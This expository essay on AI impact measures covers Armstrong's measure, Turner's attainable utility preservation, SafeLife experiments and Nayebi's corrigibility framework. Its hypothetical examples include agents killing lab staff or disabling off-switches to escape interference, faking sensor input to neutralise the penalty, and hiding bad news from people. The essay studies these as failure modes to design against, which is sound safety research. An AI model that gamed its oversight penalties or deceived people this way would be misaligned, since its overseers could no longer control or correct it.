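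This argument is about what people mean by impact, so it doesn't rule out a physical measure as a rough safeguard. A designer could exclude the stars by counting only changes on Earth, but the gravel would still score ten orders of magnitude higher than the surgery.

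## Measuring the change in an agent's expected utility

Turner's account of impact suggests another way to measure it. A designer could pick a goal and calculate how much the agent's action changes someone's prospects of achieving it. For example, a technician in the laboratory can order supplies, switch the machine off, complain to the hospital's managers and go home to her family. If the agent kills or lobotomises her, she can do almost none of these things, and the prospects of anyone she helped or hindered change too. A penalty on such changes might therefore rise when the agent attacks her, even without a definition of killing or lobotomising.

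The designer still has to choose an auxiliary utility, v, to measure the change, and decide which agent is supposed to be pursuing it. In 2015 Stuart Armstrong proposed a measure based on hypothetical agents. Turner's AUP, introduced in 2018, uses the penalised agent's own abilities.

### How much an event matters to a utility function

Armstrong starts from a question about information. If someone wanted to predict the future, how much would it help them to know whether the AI was ever turned on? For an AI with little impact, it should hardly help at all. He measures the importance of an event X to a utility function v as

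|E(v|X) − E(v|¬X)|

E(v|X) is the expected value of v if X happens, and E(v|¬X) is its expected value if X does not happen. The outer bars give the size of the difference, regardless of its direction. Let X be the event that turns the AI on, and let v be the share of a region's steel that ends up as staples. If turning the AI on lowers the expected value of v from 5 per cent to 4 per cent, the importance of X to v is 0.01.

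A single v could easily miss a disaster that has nothing to do with staples. Armstrong therefore uses a large class of utility functions, V, and sets the penalty by the one that X affects most:

R = max |E(v|X) − E(v|¬X)|

where the maximum runs over every v in V. If the AI badly affects one function in a million, the maximum is large, whereas an average would barely change. Armstrong also allows a soft maximum, which gives most of the weight to the largest differences without ignoring the rest.

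Armstrong and Levinstein give a similar formula, but they also take the maximum over sets of other facts that an observer might already know. This detects the impact of an AI whose existence matters only in combination with something else, such as a shortage of the drug it makes. They suggest that the AI, or some other superintelligence, could choose a class of functions likely to contain whatever people care about, without anyone having to say which function was the right one. They would then add various other functions in case the AI found an unforeseen weakness.

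Some utility functions would make the maximum useless. Armstrong's example is a v that rewards staples if the AI was turned on and paperclips if it wasn't. Anyone pursuing that goal would badly need to know whether X happened, however harmless the AI was. A simpler case is a v that equals 1 if X happens and 0 if it doesn't. The importance of X to this v is always 1, so if all the utilities lie between 0 and 1, R is 1 for every plan and the agent behaves as if it had no penalty.

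V must therefore exclude utility functions that depend directly on X. It must include those that X affects through its consequences, since a staple-maker should care if the AI uses up all the steel. Armstrong assumes that such a class exists. He also wants V to be as broad as possible, so large that nothing in the universe could check its functions one at a time. The AI would then have to estimate the maximum by reasoning about V as a whole.

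### The imaginary rival

Expected values can also stay about the same when an AI has a much larger impact. Suppose nobody in the region is trying to make staples. The forecast for staples will be about 5 per cent if the AI runs a drug trial, and may still be about 5 per cent if the AI seizes the whole region to look for drugs.

Armstrong's remedy is to imagine an expansionist agent, which tries to fill as much of the universe as it can reach with something such as staples. It needs resources everywhere, so it will eventually either discover any other influential agent or find that its plans keep going wrong. If the AI makes no difference even to this rival, the AI can't be very influential. Nobody has to build the rival, because the AI only estimates what would happen if an extremely unlikely event, Y, turned the rival on.

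The table gives some invented forecasts for v, the share of steel made into staples.

| What the AI does | Without the rival | With the rival |
|---|---|---|
| It is never turned on | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| It runs the drug trial | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| It seizes the region | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Without the rival, the AI's importance is zero even if it seizes the region. With the rival, it is 0.01 for the trial and 0.45 for the seizure.

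These differences have no natural unit, so Armstrong compares them with the rival's importance. If the AI runs the trial, the rival's arrival raises v from 0.05 to 0.89, so the rival's importance is 0.84, far more than the AI's 0.01. If the AI seizes the region, the rival's importance falls to 0.40, which is less than the AI's 0.45. Armstrong wants the AI to be much less important than the rival, and about equally important whether or not the rival exists. The trial meets both conditions, but the seizure meets neither.

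Armstrong concedes that "much less" is vague, since an AI could do terrible damage and still matter far less than an agent that would consume the galaxy. He therefore suggests comparing the AI with something weaker, such as a maximiser that people could easily thwart or a single human being. To measure how much one person matters, the AI would compare futures with and without an event that might lead to that person's death. This scale is much easier to interpret, but Armstrong would ideally define a person's death in general terms, which is the kind of definition designers were hoping to avoid. They might not need one if they specify a particular event that would kill a particular person.

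### What the agent could achieve if it tried

AUP replaces expected utility with attainable utility. In *Towards a new impact measure*, Turner compares the distinction to the one between the dollars someone has and the additional dollars they could get within a year by acting optimally.

Suppose that in the laboratory, v rewards the agent for printing blue labels. The agent is looking for a drug and doesn't plan to print any labels, so the expected number is zero whether it runs the trial or kills the staff. But it could print many more if it killed the staff, because nobody would stop it from using the printer all night. Armstrong needs a rival v-maximiser to detect this change, since the expected value of v is then roughly what the rival can attain. AUP needs no rival because it calculates what the penalised agent would achieve if it started maximising v itself.

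The formula in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) and in Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − (λ/|𝓡|) Σ |Q*ᵢ(s,a) − Q*ᵢ(s,∅)|

The letter R has a different meaning here from the one it has in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula:

- R(s,a) is the task reward for taking action a in situation s. It does the job that u did before, and the penalty is everything after the minus sign.
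- 𝓡 is a set of auxiliary reward functions, and |𝓡| is the number of functions in it. These serve as the auxiliary utilities.
- Q*ᵢ(s,a) is the most that the agent could expect to collect of auxiliary reward i if it took action a now and then pursued nothing but i. Rewards that arrive later count for slightly less.
- Q*ᵢ(s,∅) is the same quantity if the agent takes the null action now and starts pursuing i afterwards.
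- λ sets the weight of the penalty, as μ did before.

The sum runs over all the auxiliary rewards, and dividing by |𝓡| turns it into an average. The agent calculates how well it could do on each one and is penalized for the difference its action makes.

Researchers call Q*ᵢ an optimal Q-value. The host of AXRP explains that Q-values measure how well someone can achieve their goals. In *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, Turner recalls that AIXI's method of planning inspired his idea and that he didn't consider its resemblance to ordinary Q-values until several months later. His 2018 version covered every computable utility function instead of a chosen set.

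The staff affect the penalty only as part of the environment that determines what the agent can do, because nothing in the formula represents another agent.

### Why gains count as well as losses

Turner begins with the idea that a bad impact is a decrease in our ability to achieve our goals. Without the word "bad", an impact is any change in that ability, up or down. A penalty based on this definition therefore also applies when an agent becomes more capable.

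He also has a practical reason, which is that agents can cause trouble by lowering their attainable values or by raising them. An agent that turns the planet into paperclips has spent matter and energy that it could have used for almost any other purpose, so its attainable values fall. An agent that disables its off switch or develops a powerful general-purpose algorithm can do better at nearly everything, so its attainable values rise. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek such advantages, a tendency called instrumental convergence. An agent that only makes its paperclip machine a bit more efficient gains little that would help with other goals, so AUP penalises it lightly.

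Turner doubted that relative reachability, which penalises only lost options, would discourage an agent from accumulating power. He also thought it might give the agent an extra reason to avoid being shut down, since an agent that is off can't reach any states.

Taking the absolute value of each difference also prevents gains and losses from cancelling out. Suppose an action raises one attainable value by 0.4 and lowers another by 0.4. The plain average of the changes is zero, but the average of their absolute values is 0.4.

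Turner proved that an agent cannot change its ability to pursue one utility function u without changing its ability to pursue at least one other. If an action lets the agent do better at u, it makes some observations that score highly on u more likely. Some other utility function also gives those observations a high score, so the agent can now do better at that one too. The same reasoning applies to actions that make the agent do worse at u. A penalty that covers every computable utility function therefore can't be exactly zero for any action that helps with the task. The theorem doesn't show that the penalty will be large, and if a designer picks two auxiliary rewards, the action may not change the agent's ability to pursue either.

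### The laboratory again

Suppose waiting earns the agent a task reward of 0, running the trial earns 0.8, and killing or lobotomising the staff earns 1. Attacking the staff now earns 0.2 more than running the trial, compared with 0.08 more in the earlier version of the example. The designers have given the agent two pointless auxiliary goals, to print blue labels and to keep a robot arm raised. The table shows how well it could do at each goal after each action. All the numbers are invented.

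| Action | Task reward | Attainable labels | Attainable arm-raising | Mean change from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Run the trial | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.015 |
| Kill the staff | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Lobotomise the staff | 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.375 |

The attainable values for waiting are low because the staff would soon switch off a machine that did nothing but print labels. The trial changes them slightly, perhaps because the agent finishes with better equipment. For lobotomising, the mean change is

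(|0.75 − 0.30| + |0.70 − 0.40|) / 2 = (0.45 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.375

If λ is 0.2, the trial scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.015 = 0.797. Killing scores 0.92 and lobotomising scores 0.925, so the agent lobotomises the staff. If λ is 1, the trial scores 0.785, killing 0.60 and lobotomising 0.625, so the agent runs the trial. The trial beats lobotomising when

0.8 − 0.015λ > 1 − 0.375λ

which means that λ must be more than about 0.56. Killing is slightly easier to rule out, at about 0.52. The agent gives up on the trial and waits only if λ is above about 53. The designers therefore have a range to aim for whose upper end is 96 times its lower end, and they didn't have to define a single harm to get it.

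The penalty in this example comes entirely from counting gains, because every change in the table is an increase. If the formula counted only losses, the penalty would be zero in every row, and the agent would attack the staff at any value of λ.

The penalty reflects the agent's freedom from interference. The attainable values rise because nobody is left to switch the agent off, and they would rise similarly if the agent persuaded the managers to close the laboratory and transfer the staff to better jobs. Killing the staff incurs a slightly larger penalty than lobotomising them because passive staff still occasionally get in the way, not because death is worse. Two arbitrary goals can be enough to detect this freedom because it helps with almost any goal. The penalty may therefore be small if the victims never had any influence over the agent.

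The value of 0.30 for waiting also assumes that the chance to attack is about to disappear, for instance because the staff are going to inspect the machine. Q*ᵢ(s,∅) allows the agent to do anything after one turn of waiting, including killing the staff in order to print labels. If the agent could kill them just as easily a moment later, and each turn of delay reduced the value of its rewards by 1 per cent, the attainable values for waiting would be 0.792 and 0.693, almost as high as for killing. The mean change for killing would fall from 0.40 to 0.0075, because by this measure an agent that can already kill the staff gains little further power by doing so. Even if the trial then had no penalty, λ would have to exceed about 27 to deter the killing.

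### Choosing λ and the auxiliary goals

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, still use a penalty of the AUP form, but they observe that the original method has no principled way to set λ. Part of the difficulty is that the right value of λ depends on the scale of the auxiliary rewards. If the designers doubled every auxiliary reward, the penalty would double, and they would have to halve λ to get the same behaviour.

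Turner proposed a standard unit of impact in 2018. The designers build a small device that makes one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal, and the agent divides its penalties by the penalty for using the device. Suppose the paperclip causes a mean change of 0.001 in the laboratory. The trial then has the impact of 15 paperclips, killing 400, and lobotomising 375. The designers choose a budget of N paperclips and divide each impact by N. If N is 20, the trial scores 0.8 − 15/20 = 0.05, slightly more than waiting, and lobotomising scores far below zero.

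Turner suggested starting with a small N and raising it slowly until the agent does something useful. In this example, the agent starts running the trial when N reaches about 19 and wouldn't lobotomise anyone until N reached 1,800, so designers who stopped at the first useful behaviour would be safe by a wide margin. The procedure resembles the gradual lowering of μ that Armstrong and Levinstein distrusted, and both depend on the useful plan having a much smaller impact than the harmful ones. Turner acknowledged that the designers can't know what plans a new budget allows until they try it. The agent might also try to make the paperclip device more disruptive so that everything else looked small by comparison, so he added a prohibitive penalty for any action expected to do that.

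It also matters whether the penalty uses the average change or the largest one. Suppose the designers add 98 more auxiliary goals that none of the four actions affects. The average change for lobotomising falls from 0.375 to 0.0075, so the λ needed to deter it rises from 0.56 to about 28. The largest change is still 0.45. Irrelevant goals therefore don't weaken a penalty based on the maximum, but one badly chosen goal can ruin it, as the example of a v that depends directly on X showed.

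### Whose utility to measure

The most natural choice is to measure the utility of the people designers want to protect. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) argue for something close to this and contrast it with methods that are based only on the agent's own future abilities. In one of their examples, an agent takes a tool from a shed and carries it around all day. The agent loses nothing by keeping the tool, but people can't use it.

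The method gives the agent a set of possible value functions. Each function V scores how well things will go for somebody from a given state of the world. (Armstrong uses V for a whole class of functions.) The agent doesn't need to know exactly who else exists or what they want, because it can assign a probability to each function.

One objection to protecting people's attainable utility is that the agent could no longer help them. Suppose a new drug raises a patient's attainable utility from 0.2 to 0.7, and a lobotomy lowers a technician's from 0.6 to 0.1. A penalty on change in either direction treats the cure and the lobotomy as equally bad. One reader of Turner's work expected that an agent required to leave everyone's power unchanged would kill people to offset a cancer cure, as Arbital's distance-minimising agent might. The reader thought the agent could still give people things they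 enjoyed, such as a good television series, because watching it would hardly change what they could do afterwards.

Penalising only decreases avoids this problem. In one version of their method, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add the following term to the agent's reward when it finishes its work (leaving out a discount for delay):

α Σ P(V) min[V(s′), V(s₀)]

Here s₀ is the initial state, s′ is the final state, P(V) is the probability given to each value function, and α sets how much the agent cares about others. Because of the minimum, the agent gets no credit for raising a score above its starting level. If the patient and the technician each have a weight of one half and α is 1, curing the patient leaves the term unchanged, and lobotomising the technician lowers it by 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 the agent gains by attacking the staff.

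They note that an agent might still do harm and then do just enough good to make up for it. This could happen if one value function covers several people. A function that adds the patient's and the technician's scores starts at 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. After the agent cures the patient and lobotomises the technician, the total is still 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, so the agent receives no penalty.

Measuring people's utility also brings back much of the work that the designers hoped to avoid. Someone has to decide whose value functions to include, and each function has to score the states in the agent's model. As with consent, the technician's function must be the one she had before the operation. An agent could estimate people's rewards from its own, as in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), which describes its approach as a likely complement to impact measures. That requires people to find similar things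 rewarding to the agent, which is doubtful when the agent is a machine built to find drugs.

Turner uses the agent's own attainable utility as a proxy for people's. In 2018 he wrote that measuring what humanity can attain would be complicated, and that the proxy produces better behaviour. On AXRP, he described the aim of *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) as an agent that could do well by the goal people really wanted it to pursue, even without knowing what that goal was.

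He later argued more fully for the proxy. He conjectured that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because pursuing them gives an agent reasons to seek power. An agent that takes control of the laboratory gains options, and the staff lose theirs. If the penalty removes the advantage of gaining power, the agent has no reason to take those options away, even if it knows nothing about the staff or their wishes. Using the proxy also resolves the objection about helping. The drug raises the patient's prospects from 0.2 to 0.7, but it raises the agent's ability to print labels only from 0.30 to 0.32, so the agent incurs only a small penalty for releasing the cure.

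This argument is persuasive for harms that an agent commits to get people out of its way, as when the agent in the laboratory wants to attack the staff. It is weaker for harms that are by-products. If the cheapest way to make the drug poisons a river, the people downstream lose a great deal, but the agent's abilities may hardly change. The penalty also applies to good agents that need power. Turner accepts that AUP would probably stop an agent from single-handedly protecting the world against other dangerous AIs.

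The remaining option is to measure the change in expected utility for a hypothetical maximiser, such as Armstrong's rival. Designers then don't need to know what people want, and the AI can't lower its score just by keeping its own abilities constant. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* treats the second point as important when an agent builds a subagent, because a measure tied to the original agent's abilities may not capture what the subagent can do.

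Armstrong's earlier post, *Detecting agents and subagents*, explains why a rival makes a good detector. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants only to gather resources, receives a complete description of the world at one moment, and may pass a limited amount of that information to an active copy of itself. It would almost certainly tell the copy about any other powerful agent, because nearly every other agent uses up resources that it wants. One commenter replied that this defines powerful things rather than agents. That would matter little for a measure meant to stop an AI from taking over, but it does affect which harms count. A rival capable of overrunning a whole region would find five technicians a minor obstacle, so the number of staples it expects would barely change if the AI killed them.

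## Whether the utility measure still depends on an ontology

A designer who measures changes in utility does not have to define killing. But the designer still has to choose the inputs to the auxiliary utility function v, and those inputs may change or disappear if the agent later replaces its world-model. The function could score the agent's sensory input, variables in its world-model, or features that a program has learned from data. It could also give random scores to states of the world.

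### Sensory input

In Turner's 2018 version of AUP, presented in *Towards a new impact measure*, each auxiliary utility function takes a sequence of the agent's actions and observations and returns a number between 0 and 1. One function might reward blue camera images, and another a certain pattern of beeps. These functions can be defined without reference to people or atoms.

These definitions would still apply if the agent's model switched from atoms to quarks, because the camera would deliver the same kind of data. Only the agent's predictions would change. For example, it might find a new way to produce blue images, which would raise an attainable value. De Blanc rejected sensory input as the basis of a goal because an agent might manipulate its sensors. That objection is weaker when sensory input is used only as a gauge, since the agent isn't trying to produce blue images and gains nothing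 by holding a blue card in front of the camera.

Sensor manipulation can still spoil the measurement. Suppose the agent can display any picture on a screen beside its camera. It can then bring every utility that depends on the camera close to its maximum, whether it waits, runs the trial or kills the staff, so the penalty is close to zero (unless the staff might take the screen away). AUP would penalise the agent for acquiring the screen, because that raises many attainable values, but not for what it does afterwards.

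A new sensor causes another difficulty, because the old functions do not cover its data. The penalty is also a weighted sum, so somebody has to choose the weights. The full set of computable functions is far too large to use, so practical versions use only a few, which again raises the question of how to choose them.

### Variables in the world-model

The two pointless goals in the laboratory example, printing blue labels and keeping a robot arm raised, refer to things in the agent's model. If the model changes, the program may match "blue label" to the wrong thing or to nothing.

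A wrong match may do little harm. If the program counts green labels instead, the agent can still print many more labels once the staff are gone, so the penalty for killing the staff stays about the same. In the discussion of *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, one reader objected that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values and ontology to judge its impact on people. Another replied that pursuing a slightly wrong utility function might be catastrophic, but measuring impact with slightly wrong functions need not be. The reply seems right as long as the errors leave v connected to the agent's general abilities.

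Losing the match altogether is more dangerous. Suppose the label function returns zero whatever the agent does. The mean change falls from 0.40 to 0.15 for killing the staff and from 0.015 to 0.005 for the trial. With λ at 1, killing the staff scores 0.85 and the trial scores 0.795, so the agent kills the staff.

One version of the formula limits this damage. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, divide the total change by the total attainable value after the null action:

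R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s,∅)

If the broken function always returns zero, it adds nothing to either sum, and the scaled penalty for killing in the laboratory is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. With λ at its default of 0.67, killing scores about 0.50 and the trial 0.78, so the agent runs the trial. But if the broken function gives an attainable value of 1 for every action, the denominator rises to 1.40 and the scaled penalty for killing falls to 0.21. Killing then scores 0.86 and the agent chooses it over the trial, so whether the penalty protects the designers depends on how the definition breaks.

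The paperclip unit in Turner's 2018 proposal guards against the failure of every auxiliary utility. If making a paperclip has zero measured impact, the agent penalises every action except the null action. An agent whose auxiliary utilities had all stopped responding would therefore do nothing, and Turner suggests having it report this so that people can take it offline. However, the safeguard would not trigger if even one auxiliary utility still responded to the paperclip.

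*World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* requires only that an ontology represent what one cares about and not be as crude as "everything is a single state". Turner also observes that an existential crisis muddles people's sense of impact, which he takes as evidence that impact isn't mainly about the state of the world. This also suggests a weakness in a utility measure, since a v written in the old terms would be muddled too. One commenter objected that concepts such as "cat" and "vase" don't become meaningless when an ontology changes, because they get translated. That may be true of vases, but the carbon-14 example shows that a concept can have several possible translations.

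### Random scores

Auxiliary functions with no intended meaning don't need to be translated into a new ontology. Turner and colleagues, for example, gave every state of a small grid world a random number between 0 and 1 and used those numbers as an auxiliary reward. If the agent's list of states changed, the designers could draw new numbers.

The researchers tested this in five grids. In the first three, the agent had to reach a goal without causing a side effect, which was pushing a crate into a corner in the first grid, bumping into a pacing person in the second, and disabling its off-switch in the third. In the fourth, the agent earned its reward by saving a vase on a conveyor belt and was not supposed to put the vase back afterwards. In the fifth, a pallet was moving towards a person, and the agent was supposed to leave it alone. Completing the task earned 1 point. When scoring the agent,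 the researchers deducted 2 points for the side effect, but the agent never saw this deduction. They used 30 random functions by default.

An ordinary learning agent failed the crate, person and off-switch tests. An AUP agent with a perfect model of the grid passed all five tests. The version of relative reachability tested, which penalises the loss of reachable states, failed the off-switch and vase tests. The researchers expected it to pass every test if it also penalised gains and restarted its comparison at each step, so those two choices probably explain the difference. In the crate grid, five random functions were enough for AUP to pass. The researchers concluded that attainable values for different goals are correlated, because otherwise they would have needed an enormous number of functions before drawing one that resembled "avoid side effects".

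The test with the person is the most relevant to harms that nobody specified. Contact removed the person from the grid, and the AUP agent avoided contact although none of its random auxiliary functions was about people. But the agent still relied on an ontology, because the researchers had supplied states that distinguished grids with and without the person. If the states had recorded only the agent's position, removing the person could have affected the values of the auxiliary functions only by changing where the agent could go.

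Too much detail would also be a problem, because the random scores would average out. Suppose an action decides which of two groups of states the world ends up in, and chance picks the state within the group. If each group has only one state, the two random scores differ by a third on average. If each group has a million states, the average scores of the two groups typically differ by only about 0.0003. Raising λ wouldn't help, because making a paperclip also moves the world between huge groups of states, and the difference would be about the same size. Random functions therefore remove the need to name anything, but someone still has to choose how finely to divide the world.

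### Learned features

SafeLife, the test environment for side effects, has billions of possible states, too many for a table of random scores. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers then trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input, to summarise each view of the grid in one number. They used that number as the only auxiliary reward, without choosing what it should represent.

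The environment is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned rewards for making grey cells or removing red ones. These rewards did not depend on the fragile patterns of green cells, and the side-effect score measured how much the agent had disturbed those patterns. The table compares AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without an impact penalty.

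| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Make grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Make grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

With a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. In the last task, where the grid kept changing by itself, it usually earned no reward.

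The researchers also tried a random projection, which turns the view into a number without learning any features. It cut side effects by 48 per cent in the last task but made little difference when the agent had to remove red cells. This suggests that an auxiliary reward need not refer to anything in particular but often works better if it reflects some structure in the environment.

The reason the penalty works is less certain. In the small grids, adding auxiliary functions had reduced side effects, but in SafeLife, agents with four or eight functions did worse than agents with one. This surprised the researchers, who could not explain it. They also suspected that the penalty might be helping the agent learn its task, so the benefit may not come entirely from preserving general abilities.

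Neither experiment changed an agent's ontology partway through. The SafeLife agents had no explicit world-model to revise, and the researchers fixed the auxiliary network before they trained the agent with the penalty. The closest the researchers came to testing this was varying the number of environments. Side effects tended to increase with the number of environments, although even the worst AUP setting caused fewer than PPO. The autoencoder would still return a number for something entirely new, whether or not that number was useful.

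A commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* was more optimistic about learned representations, arguing that if an agent considers people important enough to kill, its model must give them a lot of weight, which provides an impact measure without extra work. But an agent that sees the laboratory staff as obstacles may represent only how likely they are to interfere. It has less need to represent whether they can enjoy an evening at home, so its model might give them weight for the wrong reasons.

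Later work has mostly developed the theory. Turner's 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes avoiding side effects as a game in which a person tells the agent its true objective only after a delay. Until then, the agent tries to do well on average across a range of plausible objectives. Someone has to supply that range, and the objectives need a domain just as v does. Turner says in the thesis that he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

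### Ghosts and bad news

John Wentworth raised a more basic objection in a comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*. A utility function u takes variables X from a world-model, and those variables may not correspond to anything in the real world. For example, some people believe in ghosts and care whether the ghosts are happy. If an AI has to preserve such a person's attainable utility, should it preserve E[u(X)], the utility the person expects, or u(X) itself?

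Preserving E[u(X)] leads to deceit. Someone who believes in ghosts has high attainable utility if they can do something that will convince them that many ghosts are happy, even though there are no ghosts. The alternative requires the AI to preserve the attainable happiness of actual ghosts, and it is unclear what that would mean.

Turner agreed and added another case, in which a clever AI foresees that a person will realise they are about to drive off a cliff if they keep thinking. The realisation would lower the person's estimate of what they can attain, so the AI distracts them.

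Whether the AI gains by keeping bad news from someone depends on the penalty's baseline. Suppose a technician rates her prospects at 0.6 and would lower the rating to 0.2 if she heard bad news. If the penalty compares her later rating with her present one, the AI avoids a penalty of 0.4 by distracting her. If the baseline is the null action and she would have heard the news anyway, the AI gets no penalty for waiting and a penalty of 0.4 for distracting her. But if the AI's own plan caused the bad news, her rating under the null action stays at 0.6 because there would have been no bad news to hear. The AI can then carry out the plan and avoid the penalty by hiding the result.

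Turner conceded that the formal definitions were not good enough to use as an explicit objective, because of confusion about related questions of agency. He said that AUP is meant to get around this by penalising behaviour that would catastrophically disempower people, so that the agent leaves them able to get what they want even though that isn't its goal. This answer works fairly well against the ghost example. If the agent wrongly believes in caloric, the imaginary fluid of heat, and one auxiliary utility function measures its ability to collect it, that function is no more meaningless than a random one. The objection is much stronger against methods that measure people's utility directly.

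Another commenter suggested that people's deepest values concern feelings, such as feeling loved or safe, which most changes of ontology leave alone. The commenter gave land ownership as an example of a concept that people revised to suit their other values, since it extended indefinitely upwards until air travel made that impractical. If this account is right, u has a stable input, but an AI could protect people's feeling of safety by hiding danger from them.

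### What the designer still has to identify

An agent that uses AUP still has to know which action is the null action. Armstrong's measure needs the event that switches the AI on, and his comparison with a single human being needs an event involving a person's death. A.10 and A.11 in the table are two of his numbered assumptions.

| What the designer must identify | Compared with "lobotomise" |
|---|---|
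| The null action | Much easier |
| The switch-on event | Much easier |
| The agent's own boundary | Easier for one machine, hard once it has helpers |
| An event that might kill a particular person (A.10) | Easier |
| A person's death, or birth and growth to maturity, in general (A.11) | About as hard |

The null action is the easiest to specify because it is one of the agent's own outputs, so the designers can label it without looking inside the world-model. The agent must still predict its consequences. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* also notes that some environments have no action that counts as doing nothing.

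Labelling the null action correctly isn't enough to get a sensible comparison. In the off-switch grid, the agent had two moves to disable the switch before it was shut down. As with killing the staff in the laboratory, the penalty for disabling the switch immediately was tiny, because the agent could wait one step and do almost as well. To pass the test, Turner and colleagues had to use a model to predict the result of taking an action and then doing nothing for several steps. In that comparison, the agent is still running in one future and switched off in the other.

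The switch-on event can be a signal in a wire that the designers installed. They can point to it and test it, and ethical disagreements don't affect where it begins or ends. The agent's boundary is harder to define, because attainable utility means the utility this agent could attain, and it is unclear whether that includes what a copy on another computer or a person it has hired could attain. Armstrong observed that it is hard to define an agent but much easier to produce examples of one. Examples might be enough for the hypothetical rival in his measure, but they would not settle where the penalised agent ends.

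Designers need only one physical event for A.10, so they would not have to decide whether a frozen body or a software copy counts as alive. A.11 has the same disputed cases as "kill".

Most of these items are easier to specify than "lobotomise" because the designers can point to a single instance and don't have to decide what is good for people. But the agent still has to find every item except the null action in its world-model, and find it again whenever the model changes.

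### AUP based on beliefs

A workshop paper from January 2026 extends AUP to agents that can't see the whole state of the world. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses it as part of a design for corrigibility, which means that an agent accepts shutdown and correction. The agent has five objectives. In order of weight, they are to wait for human approval, keep the off-switch usable, tell the truth, have little impact and do its task. The impact penalty is

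(1/k) Σ |E∅[uᵢ(S)] − E′[uᵢ(S)]|

Here S is the hidden state of the world and k is the number of auxiliary utilities. E′ is an expected value under the agent's beliefs after it acts, and E∅ is the expected value if it does nothing for one step. Like Armstrong's, the formula compares expected utilities, so it doesn't reflect what the agent could attain unless the designers build that into uᵢ. One of Nayebi's examples does something similar for the off-switch, scoring a state by the highest probability that someone could shut the agent down within a set number of steps.

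In Wentworth's terms, this version preserves E[u(X)], but uses the agent's beliefs instead of a person's. False pictures on a screen would not reduce the penalty if the agent knew they were false. But the auxiliary utilities now apply to hidden states, and the designers have to know what those states mean. Nayebi assumes that each state specifies whether the agent is on or off, and that a function indicates whether the off-switch works in that state. Another auxiliary utility measures whether the agent's values are unchanged. The proofs require only a varied set of auxiliary utilities, not any particular one, but those utilities must still be defined on a set of states.

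The guarantee also depends on the size of the penalty. Nayebi requires

α₄ > 2Bα₅ / |c_min|

where α₄ is the weight on low impact, α₅ is the weight on the task and B limits the size of the task utility. The quantity |c_min| acts as a minimum penalty for an action that breaks the low-impact rule. If B and α₅ are both 1 and the minimum penalty is 0.4, α₄ must be above 5. If a change of ontology reduced the penalty for killing to 0.001, α₄ would have to exceed 2,000. If it reduced the penalty to zero, no weight would be large enough, and the theorem excludes that case by assumption.

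Nayebi also proves that small errors in the learned objectives cause a limited risk of failure. For a single step, the probability of failure is at most

C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

where ε_ctrl measures errors in planning, ε_model is the largest error in the learned objective over any possible history, and C grows as the safety margins shrink. If the three margins are all 1, C is 3. With perfect planning and a model error of 0.1, the limit is 1.2, which tells us nothing because no probability can exceed 1. A program that mistook identity badges for staff could have a much larger error in exactly the histories where the staff die. The theorem would still be true, but it would no longer give the designers a useful guarantee. Nayebi says that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models and describes learning the objectives in practice as the next step.

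### Choosing two out of three

In a forum discussion, Turner suggested, with low confidence, that an impact measure might have at most two of three features: permitting large effects, needing no ontology, and making few or no assumptions about human values. He thought AUP could allow small good effects without a specified ontology or information about values. He could also imagine an agent that had large good effects and avoided catastrophes if its designers supplied an ontology, even if they assumed little about what people want.

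The other participant said they would be surprised if the second combination were possible. They gave the example of a self-driving car: a crash might be tragic but acceptable, while deliberately covering up the crash would be unacceptable. They saw no consistent way to separate acceptable failures from unacceptable ones without inferring human values. Turner replied that one definition may seem to need information about values even when a different approach to the problem does not. He argued that an AI that does only small things should not need a full specification of what people value.

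The experiments give some support to the first combination, but the researchers provided the list of states in the small grids, and an autoencoder learned the features in SafeLife. The claim that the measure needs no ontology is therefore too strong, and it would be closer to say that it doesn't need names for the harms. It is also unclear what counts as a large effect. Releasing the laboratory's drug would affect the patients a lot but the agent only a little, so AUP might permit it.

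## Whether the utility measure registers killing and lobotomising

In the laboratory example, AUP penalises the agent for attacking the staff because the staff could switch it off. But many of the people an agent might harm have no power over it, and the penalty may not register their deaths at all.

### People who cannot affect the agent

Suppose a village lies downstream of the laboratory. Nobody there knows that the agent exists, and nothing they do affects its work. If the agent killed them all, it could still print as many labels and keep its robot arm raised for as long as before. The attainable values would stay at 0.30 and 0.40, as they do when the agent waits, so the mean change would be

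(|0.30 − 0.30| + |0.40 − 0.40|) / 2 = 0

and no value of λ would produce a penalty.

A defender of AUP can reply that an agent has little reason to cause these deaths if it gains no power from them, but the deaths could still be a by-product of the task.

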